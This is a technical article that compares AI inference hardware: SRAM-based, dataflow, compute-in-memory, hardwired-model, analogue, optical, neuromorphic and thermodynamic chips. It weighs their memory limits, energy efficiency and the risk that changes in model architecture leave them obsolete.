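Most processors make decisions while a program runs, such as which thread goes next and which message gets a busy link. These decisions require circuits and make timing hard to predict. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) describes a chip with no branching, so every run of a program takes the same path at the same speed. *Nvidia Inference* (2026) explains that each vertical slice of the chip does one kind of work, such as storing numbers or multiplying matrices. Instructions travel along the slices while data flows horizontally across them, and the compiler times both so they meet in the right place.

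The same schedule covers the network. Each chip also works as a router, and because the compiler sets when every message will travel, the network has no hardware for controlling traffic. The chip's demand for current is also predictable, so the system can request more ahead of time, which reduces voltage dips by 60%.

The weakness of Groq's chips is their memory capacity. The first-generation chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM, so storing 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 300 of them, or 140 of the current Groq 3 chips, before counting any KV cache. A Groq 3 rack has 256 chips, with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM and about 40 petabytes a second of bandwidth. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters at half a byte each, would fill more than six racks.

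Long conversations further reduce the number of users a rack can serve. If one rack holds the 70 gigabytes of weights, 58 gigabytes remain. A coding session of 88,000 tokens needs 29 gigabytes of KV cache, so the whole rack would have room for two such users, compared with six on a single B300 GPU.

In return, the chips can be very fast for each user. NVIDIA reports a median of 3,431 tokens a second, or one every 291 microseconds, for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, at a context of 100,000 tokens. If the chips took turns, each reading its own part of the model, reading 31 gigabytes at 150 terabytes a second would alone take 207 microseconds. To go much faster, many chips have to work on each layer at once and combine their results with very little delay, which is why the network is scheduled so tightly.

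Each Groq 3 rack also has 12 terabytes of off-chip DDR5 memory, according to Nvidia, more than 90 times the capacity of its SRAM. The compiler can't predict exactly when data from outside the processors will arrive, so Nvidia puts a reprogrammable chip, an FPGA, between the Groq processors and anything that doesn't run on their schedule, including GPUs and external stores of KV cache.

Cerebras gets more SRAM by making a much larger chip. Factories normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, or wafer, and cut them apart. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one processor, with spare cores and connections to route around the defects that every wafer has. The company says its third-generation chip, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Two wafers can hold the 70-gigabyte model, and data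 passing between cores on the same wafer can stay on the silicon.

Data that leaves the wafer moves at only about 150 gigabytes a second. Cerebras sells an external memory system called MemoryX, which stores up to 1,200 terabytes and sends weights to the wafer one layer at a time. This works for training because thousands of tokens use each layer before the next one arrives. In decode, sending 70 gigabytes of weights for every token would take nearly half a second. For inference, Cerebras therefore keeps the weights in SRAM and spreads a large model over several wafers. Only each token's activations then cross between wafers, about 16 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B.

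Chips that rely on SRAM also gain less than others from better manufacturing. Google's engineers found that SRAM density had grown more slowly than logic density. Between 2017 and 2025, the main on-chip memory of Google's TPUs quadrupled, while their peak arithmetic speed rose about a hundredfold. Cerebras's wafer had 40 gigabytes of SRAM in its second generation and 44 in its third.

### Reconfigurable dataflow

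SambaNova's chips keep weights in several kinds of memory and are designed to reduce the traffic between them. A GPU usually runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each read their inputs from memory and write their results back. On a SambaNova chip, the compiler gives each of several operations its own area and connects the areas so that results pass from one to the next through SRAM. The compiler can rearrange these connections for another model. SambaNova calls this "reconfigurable dataflow".

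The SN40L, which SambaNova introduced in 2023, has 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units. It has 520 megabytes of SRAM, 64 gigabytes of HBM and up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. In tests by the company's engineers, using dataflow to combine operations made programs 2 to 13 times as fast as running the operations separately on the same chip. This comparison doesn't show an advantage over GPUs, whose programmers can also combine kernels.

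The production line saves little memory traffic during decode, because the intermediate results for one token take up kilobytes, while the weights take up gigabytes and still have to come from HBM. It helps mainly by removing the pauses between operations. An operator can use the large outside memory to store many models and load each into HBM when a request requires it.

### Arithmetic inside the memory

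A normal SRAM block delivers one row of data at a time to circuits outside it. d-Matrix, an American startup, builds multipliers and adders into the blocks, so the weights stay in place during multiplication. The circuits are digital and give the same results as ordinary arithmetic units. A d-Matrix Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of this memory, with 150 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and up to 256 gigabytes of slower, low-power DRAM. The 70-gigabyte model would need 35 cards to run from the fast memory. Fractile, a British startup, is also developing inference chips that compute in memory.

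DRAM would provide more room. *Sangam* (2025) proposes DRAM chiplets, small chips that share a package, with many 8-by-8 arrays of cells beside the memory. The arrays are small because decode multiplies large weight matrices by only a few tokens at a time, and a batch of eight fills an 8-row array. Sangam is a research design, and it faces the difficulties that Ma and Patterson raised about processors in memory, which are managing heat and dividing up a model.

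The table compares the fast memory in each design. The last column gives the time needed to read all of it once.

| Processor | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Number to hold 70 GB | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | HBM | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 1 | 15 ms |
| TPU 8i | HBM | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1 | 33 ms |
| Groq, first generation | SRAM | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 305 | 0.003 ms |
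| Groq 3 | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 140 | 0.003 ms |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2 | 0.002 ms |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | SRAM | 2 GB | 150 TB/s | 35 | 0.013 ms |

If weights and caches fill a TPU 8i's memory, and the chip has to read all of it at every step, no user can get more than 30 tokens a second. SRAM removes that limit, but each model then needs many more chips.

### Different chips for prefill and decode

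Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, so a chip that is good at both has expensive parts idle in each phase. Many operators already run the two phases on separate groups of identical GPUs. When prefill finishes, the first group sends the KV cache to the second, which generates the answer. The next step would be to use a different kind of chip for each group.

Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, designed one chip for prefill and another for decode, and compared them with an H100 in simulation. They first found that cutting the simulated H100's memory bandwidth by 40% lengthened prefill by only 17%, and that halving its cores lengthened decode by only 22%.

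One design uses separate chips for prefill and decode. The prefill chip has larger systolic arrays and replaces HBM with GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in gaming graphics cards. The decode chip keeps the H100's HBM but has smaller arrays and caches.

| Compared with a simulated H100 | Prefill chip | Decode chip |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill speed | 108% | 69% |
| Decode speed | 80% | 97% |
| Manufacturing cost of processor and memory | 48% | 88% |
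| Rated power | 596 W (H100: 700 W) | 507 W |

The decode chip's smaller processor saves power but little money, because HBM makes up most of the cost. At the paper's price of $9 a gigabyte, the memory costs $720, while the H100's processor costs only $315.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated whole clusters using records of real requests to Microsoft's services. For code completion, where the median request had 1,500 tokens of input and 13 of output, they compared a cluster of 25 machines, each with eight H100s, to a specialised cluster of 18 prefill machines and 7 decode machines. The specialised cluster handled the same 70 requests a second with 41% lower hardware cost and 18% lower rated power. For chat, which has longer answers, the savings were 19% in cost and 17% in power.

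These savings may not carry over to a buyer today. The costs include only making the processor and memory, not packaging, networking, design or the seller's margin. The main tests used BLOOM, a 2022 model with a very large KV cache. The prefill chip also became slower than the H100 for prompts above about 12,000 tokens, because attention then needs more bandwidth and general arithmetic than the chip provides. Coding agents now send far longer prompts, although splitting a prompt into chunks or reusing an existing KV cache would help.

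Nvidia planned a prefill chip of its own, Rubin CPX. StorageReview reports that the idea evolved into a rack of Groq processors, which speeds up decode instead. NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production. It can share work with Rubin GPUs in three ways:

- The GPUs handle prefill and send over the KV cache once per turn, and the Groq processors then run decode from weights in SRAM, as Jon Peddie Research describes.
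- The GPUs keep the KV cache and do the attention part of every layer, while the Groq processors do the other main part, the feed-forward network, which contains most of the weights.
- The Groq processors run a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, and the GPUs check the guesses with the full model. Each side keeps its own cache, and only the guessed tokens travel between them.

In the second arrangement, the caches don't have to fit into 128 gigabytes of SRAM. But the numbers for each token have to travel from one rack to the other and back in every layer, which makes 160 crossings per token in a model with 80 layers. Nvidia hides part of the resulting delay by dividing the requests into small batches, so that the GPUs work on one while the Groq processors work on another.

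According to Nvidia's own curves, adding Groq processors to GPUs raises the highest speed per user up to fivefold. Total throughput per watt falls as the Groq processors take on more of the work, and GPUs alone remain the most efficient when users can accept slower responses. Amazon is pursuing a similar combination of its Trainium chips and Cerebras processors, according to Futurum's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*.

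OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run prefill and decode in one uniform pool of chips instead of on separate hardware. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) explains why. The balance between input and output changes during the day, and has also shifted as models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to working as agents. If prefill demand rises in a divided cluster, requests queue while decode chips sit idle, and the reverse happens when decode demand rises, so an operator has to keep spare capacity for both. In a uniform pool, some parts of each chip may be idle, but any chip can take the next request.

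Moving the KV cache takes time and power as well. The 29 gigabytes for an 88,000-token context would take about 0.6 seconds over one link of 50 gigabytes a second, the speed that Zhang and colleagues assume for each chip. Eight links together would take less than a tenth of a second, compared with at least 2.7 seconds of arithmetic for the prefill on a B200 or B300. The transfer is therefore acceptable for a long new prompt on a well-connected machine. The constant exchanges of speculative decoding are harder to justify, and OpenAI keeps the guessing model and the full model on the same chips.

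Shan and colleagues accept that separate pools can still work better when demand is large, stable and predictable, especially on GPUs, which need large batches of one kind of work to reach good throughput. OpenAI's choice surprised them because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain significantly from separating the phases, even when all the chips are identical. Google also separates the phases for its Gemini models. With identical chips, an operator can correct a bad split by reassigning machines in software.

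Zhang and colleagues tried to preserve some of that flexibility by designing each chip to run the other phase as well. When they switched the simulated code-completion cluster to chat, it handled 55 requests a second instead of 70. It still cost 23% less than the H100s needed for the same work, though its rated power was 7% higher. They suggest keeping some ordinary GPUs in reserve for traffic that changes quickly. This approach addresses much of OpenAI's objection for chips as mildly specialised as Zhang's, but less of it for a Groq rack, which has little room for the caches of long prompts and can't easily take over prefill when demand for very fast answers drops.

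## What happens when the models change?

A shift in traffic, such as from code completion to chat, can leave specialised chips partly idle, but a change in the models could cost the chips' owners far more. Anyone who builds such a chip is betting that models will keep needing the same calculations, in roughly the same proportions, for as long as the chip is in use. The startups Etched and Taalas have made unusually large bets of this kind. Etched announced a chip that could run only transformers, and Taalas makes a chip that can run only one model.

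### A chip for transformers only

The transformer, a network built around attention, dates from 2017 and is the basis of nearly all current language models. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. It could not run older image generators, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 or the models that choose Instagram's advertisements. The company wrote that if another architecture replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless".

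Etched based its case on a count of transistors. An H100 GPU has 528 tensor cores, each with 512 multiply-add circuits of about 10,000 transistors. That makes 2.7 billion transistors, or 3.3% of the chip's 80 billion. Etched argued that most of the rest make the GPU programmable, so a chip for one algorithm could fit far more of these circuits. It also expected to keep over 90% of them busy, compared with about 30% on a GPU.

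The 3.3% figure exaggerates the possible gain. A transformer chip also needs on-chip memory and connections to HBM, which take up much of a GPU's area. Both power and area limit a chip. By Dally's estimates, programmability accounts for little of the energy a modern GPU uses for matrix work, so a chip packed with extra multipliers at the same voltage would soon reach its power limit. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes arithmetic circuits that address this problem by running at less than half the voltage of most AI chips, which should cut the energy per operation to about a quarter. But low voltage works just as well in chips for other kinds of network.

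Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips could run Llama 3 70B at 500,000 tokens a second, enough to replace 160 H100s. Each test request had 2,048 input tokens and 128 output tokens, so the server processed 17 tokens for every output token. If the 500,000 includes only output tokens, each chip would need about 149 petaflops, 33 times as much as a B300 has. If it also includes input tokens, each chip would need 8.75 petaflops, about twice as much as a B300 has. The second reading is far more plausible, and it means the server would produce only about 29,000 output tokens a second.

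Etched's choice of test was also a bet on how people would use transformers. It assumed a batch in which the chip reads one new prompt while writing answers for 127 other users. By Etched's figures, this batch needs 304 trillion operations and 212 gigabytes of weights and caches, or about 1,400 operations per byte, which suits a chip that can do a great deal of arithmetic. But if those 127 users had coding sessions of 88,000 tokens, their caches alone would take 3.7 terabytes, and the ratio would fall below 100. Transformers stayed dominant, as Etched predicted, but people's use of them changed.

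Etched has since dropped the restriction. By June 2026 its systems were running Mamba as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026). Mamba is a state-space model, one of the alternatives that Etched had said would make its chips useless. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in Etched, says its thesis "expanded to inference more broadly". Etched shipped its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street, which also led its latest funding round, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026). eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* noted that the company had released no third-party benchmarks, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the added flexibility had slowed the chips.

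### A chip for one model

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, stores a model's weights in the chip's wiring. A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wires above them, and prints each layer through a stencil called a mask. In mask-programmed read-only memory, the wires determine the data. A cell with a connection at a certain point might represent a 1, and a cell without one a 0. Taalas uses the same transistors for every model and changes only two metal layers, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

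Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told the outlet that a single transistor both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies the input by it. The company hasn't revealed how. The chip might multiply an input by each of the 16 possible weights once, then use the wiring for each weight to select the right product. Whatever the method, the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory.

Taalas's first chip, HC1, holds the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 815 square millimetres of silicon. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with about 1,000 tokens each of input and output. A B300 GPU that stores the same model at one byte per weight could give one user at most about 1,000 tokens a second. HC1's answers are somewhat worse than a GPU's because it compresses the weights to 3 or 6 bits each. Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format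 in its second generation.

A server with ten HC1 cards uses 2,500 watts. If each card serves one request at a time, the server produces 68 million tokens a second per megawatt. With 1,500 tokens of context, a B300 serving a single user can produce at most 0.5 million per megawatt, so HC1 is more than 130 times as efficient. With 128 users, the B300's limit rises to 16 million and HC1 is only about four times as efficient, but each B300 user then gets only 240 tokens a second. HC1 is therefore most valuable to customers who need very fast answers.

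Larger models are harder to support because they need many chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion weights per chip, so DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need about 80. Taalas has published a speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, but Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists that figure as simulated.

Long contexts are a problem too, because the KV cache changes constantly and has to go in SRAM. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the cache at two bytes per number, half a gigabyte of SRAM would hold about 3,800 tokens. An 88,000-token coding session would need 11.5 gigabytes.

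Users can still adjust the maximum context length after manufacture and fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to each fixed matrix of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter represents the correction as the product of two thin matrices with 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many, and the chip can keep these in SRAM.

XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* describes two further options. The read-only memory can store positions in a lookup table instead of weights, and the operator can load a new table. Changing a table entry changes every weight that shares it by the same amount, so the operator can't correct one weight alone. Switches between the chip's blocks also let the operator change how the layers connect. XPU.pub thinks that these options could let a chip run later releases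 based on the same original model, but that the gains still don't justify the risk of obsolescence for most uses.

AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). XPU.pub suggests that GPUs could handle prefill while Taalas chips handle decode. For long contexts, it might work better to leave attention and its cache on the GPUs throughout, as Nvidia can do with its Groq processors.

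### How long does the model have to last?

Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in two months, and XPU.pub puts the time needed at less than three. Suppose it takes three months, and the developer replaces the model 12 months after releasing it. The chips then have nine months of useful work. A GPU can switch to the next model and might last five years, or 60 months. Ignoring power and the cost of new masks, the two cost the same per token if the fixed chip's monthly output per dollar of purchase price exceeds the GPU's by this factor:

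advantage needed = GPU's life ÷ (model's life − time to make the chip)

In this case the factor is 60 ÷ 9, or 6.7. The factor rises to 20 if the model lasts only six months and falls to 2.9 if the model lasts two years. A developer who hands over the weights three months before release gets the full 12 months of use, which lowers the factor from 6.7 to 5.

Bajic claims that Taalas's hardware costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternatives for Llama 3.1 8B. If the same ratio held for the selling price and for larger models, the chip would pay off easily over 12 months and break even over six. But the developer would still need GPUs for the first three months, and would then have to find another use for them.

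HC1 itself took much longer than three months. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, points out that the Llama model dates from July 2024. The chip appeared 19 months later, although that time included developing the whole technology. The Next Platform is more optimistic about how long models will stay in use, because users become attached to old ones and object when a company withdraws them.

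### What has changed since 2017

A chip that isn't tied to one set of weights can stay useful longer, but only if it suits later kinds of model. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carried forward a fixed-size summary. Most image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. Transformers have since replaced both in most uses, and have themselves changed.

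| Change | Resource in greater demand | Effect on a fixed design |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers replace recurrent and convolutional networks | Arithmetic in prefill, memory capacity and bandwidth in decode | A chip built for convolutions loses most of its work |
| Mixture of experts | Memory capacity and links between chips | Hurts chips with little room for weights |
| Compressed attention | Arithmetic | Helps chips with little room for caches |
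| Sparse attention | Scattered memory reads | Hurts chips that schedule every read in advance |
| Linear-attention hybrids | General arithmetic, small fast memory | Helps chips with little room for caches, but a transformer-only chip can't run them |
| Text diffusion | Arithmetic | Makes very fast memory less valuable |

Mixture-of-experts models are especially awkward for Taalas. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 3% of its weights for each token, but a hardwired chip needs silicon for all of them.

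Compressed attention stores a shortened version of each token's keys and values. DeepSeek V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, while Llama 3 70B stores 2,048. DeepSeek's 128 attention heads all use the same compressed entry, so the chip does about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads, compared with 8 for Llama. Sparse attention reads only part of the cache. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for each new token, and this selection can't be predicted when the model is compiled.

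Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses linear attention in three of every four layers. These layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, much like older recurrent networks. If Llama 3 70B worked this way, the cache for an 88,000-token session would shrink from 29 gigabytes to about 7, plus the small summaries.

Text diffusion would be a bigger change, because the model writes a whole block of tokens at once and improves it over several passes. If it writes 256 tokens in 32 passes, the chip reads the weights 32 times instead of 256 and does 32 times as much arithmetic. A GPU serving one user has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity for this, but a chip that relies on SRAM would lose much of its advantage.

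Google's chip designers have dealt with such changes for a decade. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues report that BERT, a transformer model introduced in 2018, already made up 28% of Google's TPU inference work by 2020. They conclude that inference chips must be programmable enough to handle new kinds of model. The memory and arithmetic that models needed were also each growing by about 1.5 times a year, or more than sevenfold over five years, so the designers advise leaving room for growth. Choosing a number format was risky too. The first TPU was built for integers, but some applications needed floating point, which later TPUs added.

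### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence how models change, because researchers choose their ideas partly according to the chips they have. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. She warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an example of an approach researchers might neglect because chip makers have optimised their hardware for transformers.

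Etched used the same argument in 2024 to defend its bet on transformers. Engineers had tuned GPUs and their software for transformers, so Etched expected alternatives to struggle to catch up. It was only partly right, since hybrids such as Qwen3.5 have appeared anyway. GPUs are flexible enough for researchers to try them.

The lottery is a bigger problem for Nvidia's rivals, because they have to run models that researchers shaped for Nvidia's chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek designed its experts to fit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and that TPUs run them poorly. The attention heads that fill only half or a quarter of a TPU's systolic array are a similar case. A test on popular open models therefore partly measures how well a rival chip runs models shaped for GPUs.

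*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet or by designing algorithms and chips together. Google can design Gemini and its TPUs together. OpenAI says it took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. A company that works this fast can plan a chip around models its researchers are already developing, though the chip may still have to run later models for several years.

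For the few companies that design both chips and leading models, this answers Hooker's argument, but it helps much less for a cloud company that rents out chips to run other people's models. A developer's interest in fitting models to its own hardware doesn't help the owners of different hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, fits TPUs poorly. Independent chip makers have to get their information from customers, and Etched says it made its design decisions "hand-in-hand" with leading AI companies and cloud providers.

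## Could analogue, optical or brain-inspired chips do better?

The chips described so far all do their arithmetic with digital circuits. Some research groups and startups want to use the physics of electric currents, light or random noise instead, and they project efficiencies at least 100 times that of a GPU.

Such a projection usually covers only part of the system. If multiplication takes 30% of the energy used for inference and a new technology reduces that to zero, the gain for the whole system is at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times, by the limit formula. If the technology also needed converters that used 10% of the original total, the gain would fall to 1.25 times. In decode for a single user, where arithmetic takes less than 0.5% of the energy, a new way of multiplying can't help much unless it also avoids fetching the weights.

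### Analogue memory arrays

An analogue memory array avoids fetching the weights. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through the cell. A converter turns each input into a voltage and applies it to a row of cells. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up where they join. If a column has conductances of 2 and 3 and its rows receive voltages of 5 and 6, currents of 10 and 18 join to make 28, the same sum that the systolic array took two steps to produce. A second converter turns the total into a digital number.

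*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections that analogue compute-in-memory chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an A100, Nvidia's 2020 GPU, for models that fit on the chips' arrays.

The output converter is a bottleneck. With 512 rows, 8-bit inputs and weights accurate to about 4 bits, an exact column sum needs 8 + 4 + 9 = 21 bits, or about two million levels, while a 6-bit converter has only 64 levels. Finer converters take more area and energy, so designers use coarse ones and accept the rounding error.

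The cells are also inexact, because programming sets each conductance only approximately, every reading adds noise, and the stored values drift over time. Karfakis and Gupta simulated running Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. Its average score on four language tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to what guessing would achieve.

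Karfakis and Gupta raised it to 72.2% without retraining. A few very large values force the cells and converters to cover a wide range, which leaves few levels for everything else. Their method subtracts the average input in advance and mixes the rows and columns of each weight matrix to spread the large values out. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards, which adds less than 1% to the number of operations. IBM's Analog Foundation Models project of 2025 instead retrained models on billions of tokens with simulated hardware errors. In the same simulated setting, retraining raised the small model Phi-3-mini from 72.9% to 79.7%, while Karfakis and Gupta's method reached 78.4% without retraining.

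Tests on real chips show larger losses. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips did the weight multiplications in the transformer layers, and digital hardware did the rest. The weights had random errors of about 15% of their size, although errors of about 3% are enough to worsen Llama 3 8B's results by 2%. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%.

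Scores fell less with text diffusion. An ordinary language model can't revise a token once it has written it, so a wrong one makes later errors more likely, whereas a diffusion model can leave doubtful tokens blank until it has filled in more of the text. LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8% with 256 passes. Doubling the passes raised its score to 71.2% but doubled the time per answer to 5.6 seconds.

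Even perfect analogue arrays would leave attention to digital hardware, because keys and values are new in every conversation. In the 70-billion-parameter example, serving six users with 88,000 tokens each requires reading about 174 gigabytes of cache for every 70 gigabytes of weights. If analogue arrays eliminated the weight reads, 71% of the memory traffic would remain, so the gain could not exceed 1.4 times. With one user and 4,096 tokens, the limit would be more than 50 times.

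The arrays must also hold the whole model. IBM's *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a 2023 system that used more than 140 million memory devices for 45 million weights. Its chips had no digital cores or SRAM, which a product would need. Stacking the memory in layers would add room. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) cites evidence that mixture-of-experts models scale better on such stacks than dense models do.

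Replacing a model means reprogramming all the cells. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) leave the original weights in place and train only low-rank adapters. Because each cell has a limited number of conductance states, their method accumulates small changes until they are large enough to program. Adapters can also recover some of the accuracy lost to noise. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that adapters raised an analogue Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning task from 38% to 71%, still about 15% behind the digital version.

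### Computing with light

An optical processor can do the same multiplication and addition with light. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues built one in which the brightness of each beam represents an input (*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, 2026). A modulator for each weight dims the beam to multiply the input by that weight, and a photodiode adds up the light that reaches it. Light crosses the chip in negligible time, so a larger matrix need not take longer.

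The electronics around the optics use most of the energy. This prototype has nine inputs and three outputs, and at a projected 2.5 watts it would perform 0.022 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 2.9 for an H100. A larger grid would be more efficient, because *n* inputs and *n* outputs give *n*² multiplications for only 2*n* converters. If the power per channel stayed the same and not too much light was lost, the design would match an H100's efficiency at about 600 by 600. Researchers have so far built comparable optical grids of up to 32 by 32.

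Analogue-to-digital converters again use the most energy in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a design for computer vision. In *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025), Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues point out that most work in the field has focused on the optical parts rather than on combining them with these electronics.

Noise and rewriting weights are problems here as well. Meyer's prototype has an error of 19% on a single measurement and 11% when it averages four. Loading a new set of 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds. At that rate, producing one token with a 70-billion-weight model, which means passing all its weights through the prototype once, would take five years. Most of the delay comes from the control electronics, so engineers could shorten it considerably.

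Microsoft's analogue optical computer avoids most of the conversions. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which light multiplies the signal by the weights and analogue electronics do the other steps, with each cycle taking about 20 nanoseconds. A converter reads the signal only after it has stopped changing. Each cycle also counteracts noise by pulling the signal back towards the same answer. But the network has to be an equilibrium model, a type designed to settle in this way.

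The machine has 16 light sources, 16 detectors and 256 weights, and it can reach 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks in turn. Before the 256-weight version classifies a 784-pixel picture, a digital layer with more than 12,000 weights reduces the picture to 16 numbers, so most of the model runs digitally.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine with 100 million weights would perform 500 trillion operations a second per watt, over 100 times the efficiency of current GPUs. That figure depends on the machine using every weight two billion times a second. A dense language model producing 10,000 tokens a second in total across all its users uses each weight only 10,000 times a second during decoding. The projection may hold for the arithmetic-heavy models Microsoft has in mind, but it is a poor guide to the cost of running a chatbot.

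Lightmatter, an American startup, has run standard neural networks, unmodified, on its optical processor. According to Physics World, the processor has four 128-by-128 optical cores. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports results close to those of 32-bit digital arithmetic on BERT and ResNet, an image classifier. The processor preserves precision by using a shared scale factor for each block of numbers and amplifying the optical result before conversion so that small differences survive. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also reports text generation with NanoGPT, using a small Shakespeare dataset.

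Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 manages about 1.4 trillion per watt even at 16 bits. Lightmatter's case depends on the move to smaller number formats, because the energy optical computing uses rises steeply with precision, but GPUs have gained from that move too.

The four cores hold 65,536 weights at a time, so running a 70-billion-weight model would require refilling them from ordinary memory more than a million times per token. Lightmatter accepts that data movement would limit overall efficiency even if computation used almost no energy, and now concentrates on optical links between chips.

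A larger optical demonstration may already exist. The website Live in the Future lists a system from the startup Lumai as running Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, but gives no peak speed for it.

### Chips that compute when signals arrive

Neuromorphic chips are inspired by the brain. Each artificial neuron keeps its state in nearby memory and computes when a signal arrives from another neuron, so inactive parts of the chip use little energy. This saves the most energy when most neurons are inactive. IBM's NorthPole is also inspired by the brain, but it is a digital chip with memory spread among its cores, much like the SRAM designs described earlier.

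In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's neuromorphic chip. Every weight in the model's main layers is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The model uses a fixed-size state instead of a KV cache, so its speed stays constant as the text gets longer.

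Based on a preliminary implementation, the estimate for Loihi 2 is 41.5 tokens a second at 0.4 joules each. A transformer of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU module for devices, produced about 15 tokens a second at 0.7 joules each. But the Jetson stored each weight in 16 bits and Loihi 2 in 8, and halving the data could account for much of that difference. The Loihi 2 model also performed poorly, averaging 39.8% on six language tests, while Alibaba's Qwen2, with 500 million weights, scored 51.1%.

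Abreu and colleagues also report that Loihi 2 used at least 14 times less energy per token than an H100. But the H100 produced only 13 to 23 tokens a second in that test, although its memory could deliver 370 million 16-bit weights about 4,500 times a second. The energy gap therefore probably reflects software delays more than the GPU's limits. By the earlier roofline figures, a B300 serving one user needs at least 17 joules per token for a 70-billion-weight model, or 0.24 joules per billion weights, compared with an estimated 1.1 joules per billion for Loihi 2.

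### Chips that sample from noise

Thermodynamic computers use the noise that designers of other chips try to suppress. In one kind, circuits called probabilistic bits flip at random between 0 and 1, and the connections between them make some combinations more likely than others. A programmer sets the strengths of the connections, lets the bits flip for a while and then reads their values, which are a random sample from the distribution set by those strengths. The startup Extropic is developing such a chip, and its *TSU 101* (2025) describes the chip's input as the parameters of a probability distribution and its output as samples.

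Generating text or pictures is also a form of sampling, and Extropic promises "radically less energy" than deep learning on GPUs in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025). A design built entirely from transistors is projected to use about 10,000 times less energy, but that projection is for generating small pictures of clothes reduced to black and white.

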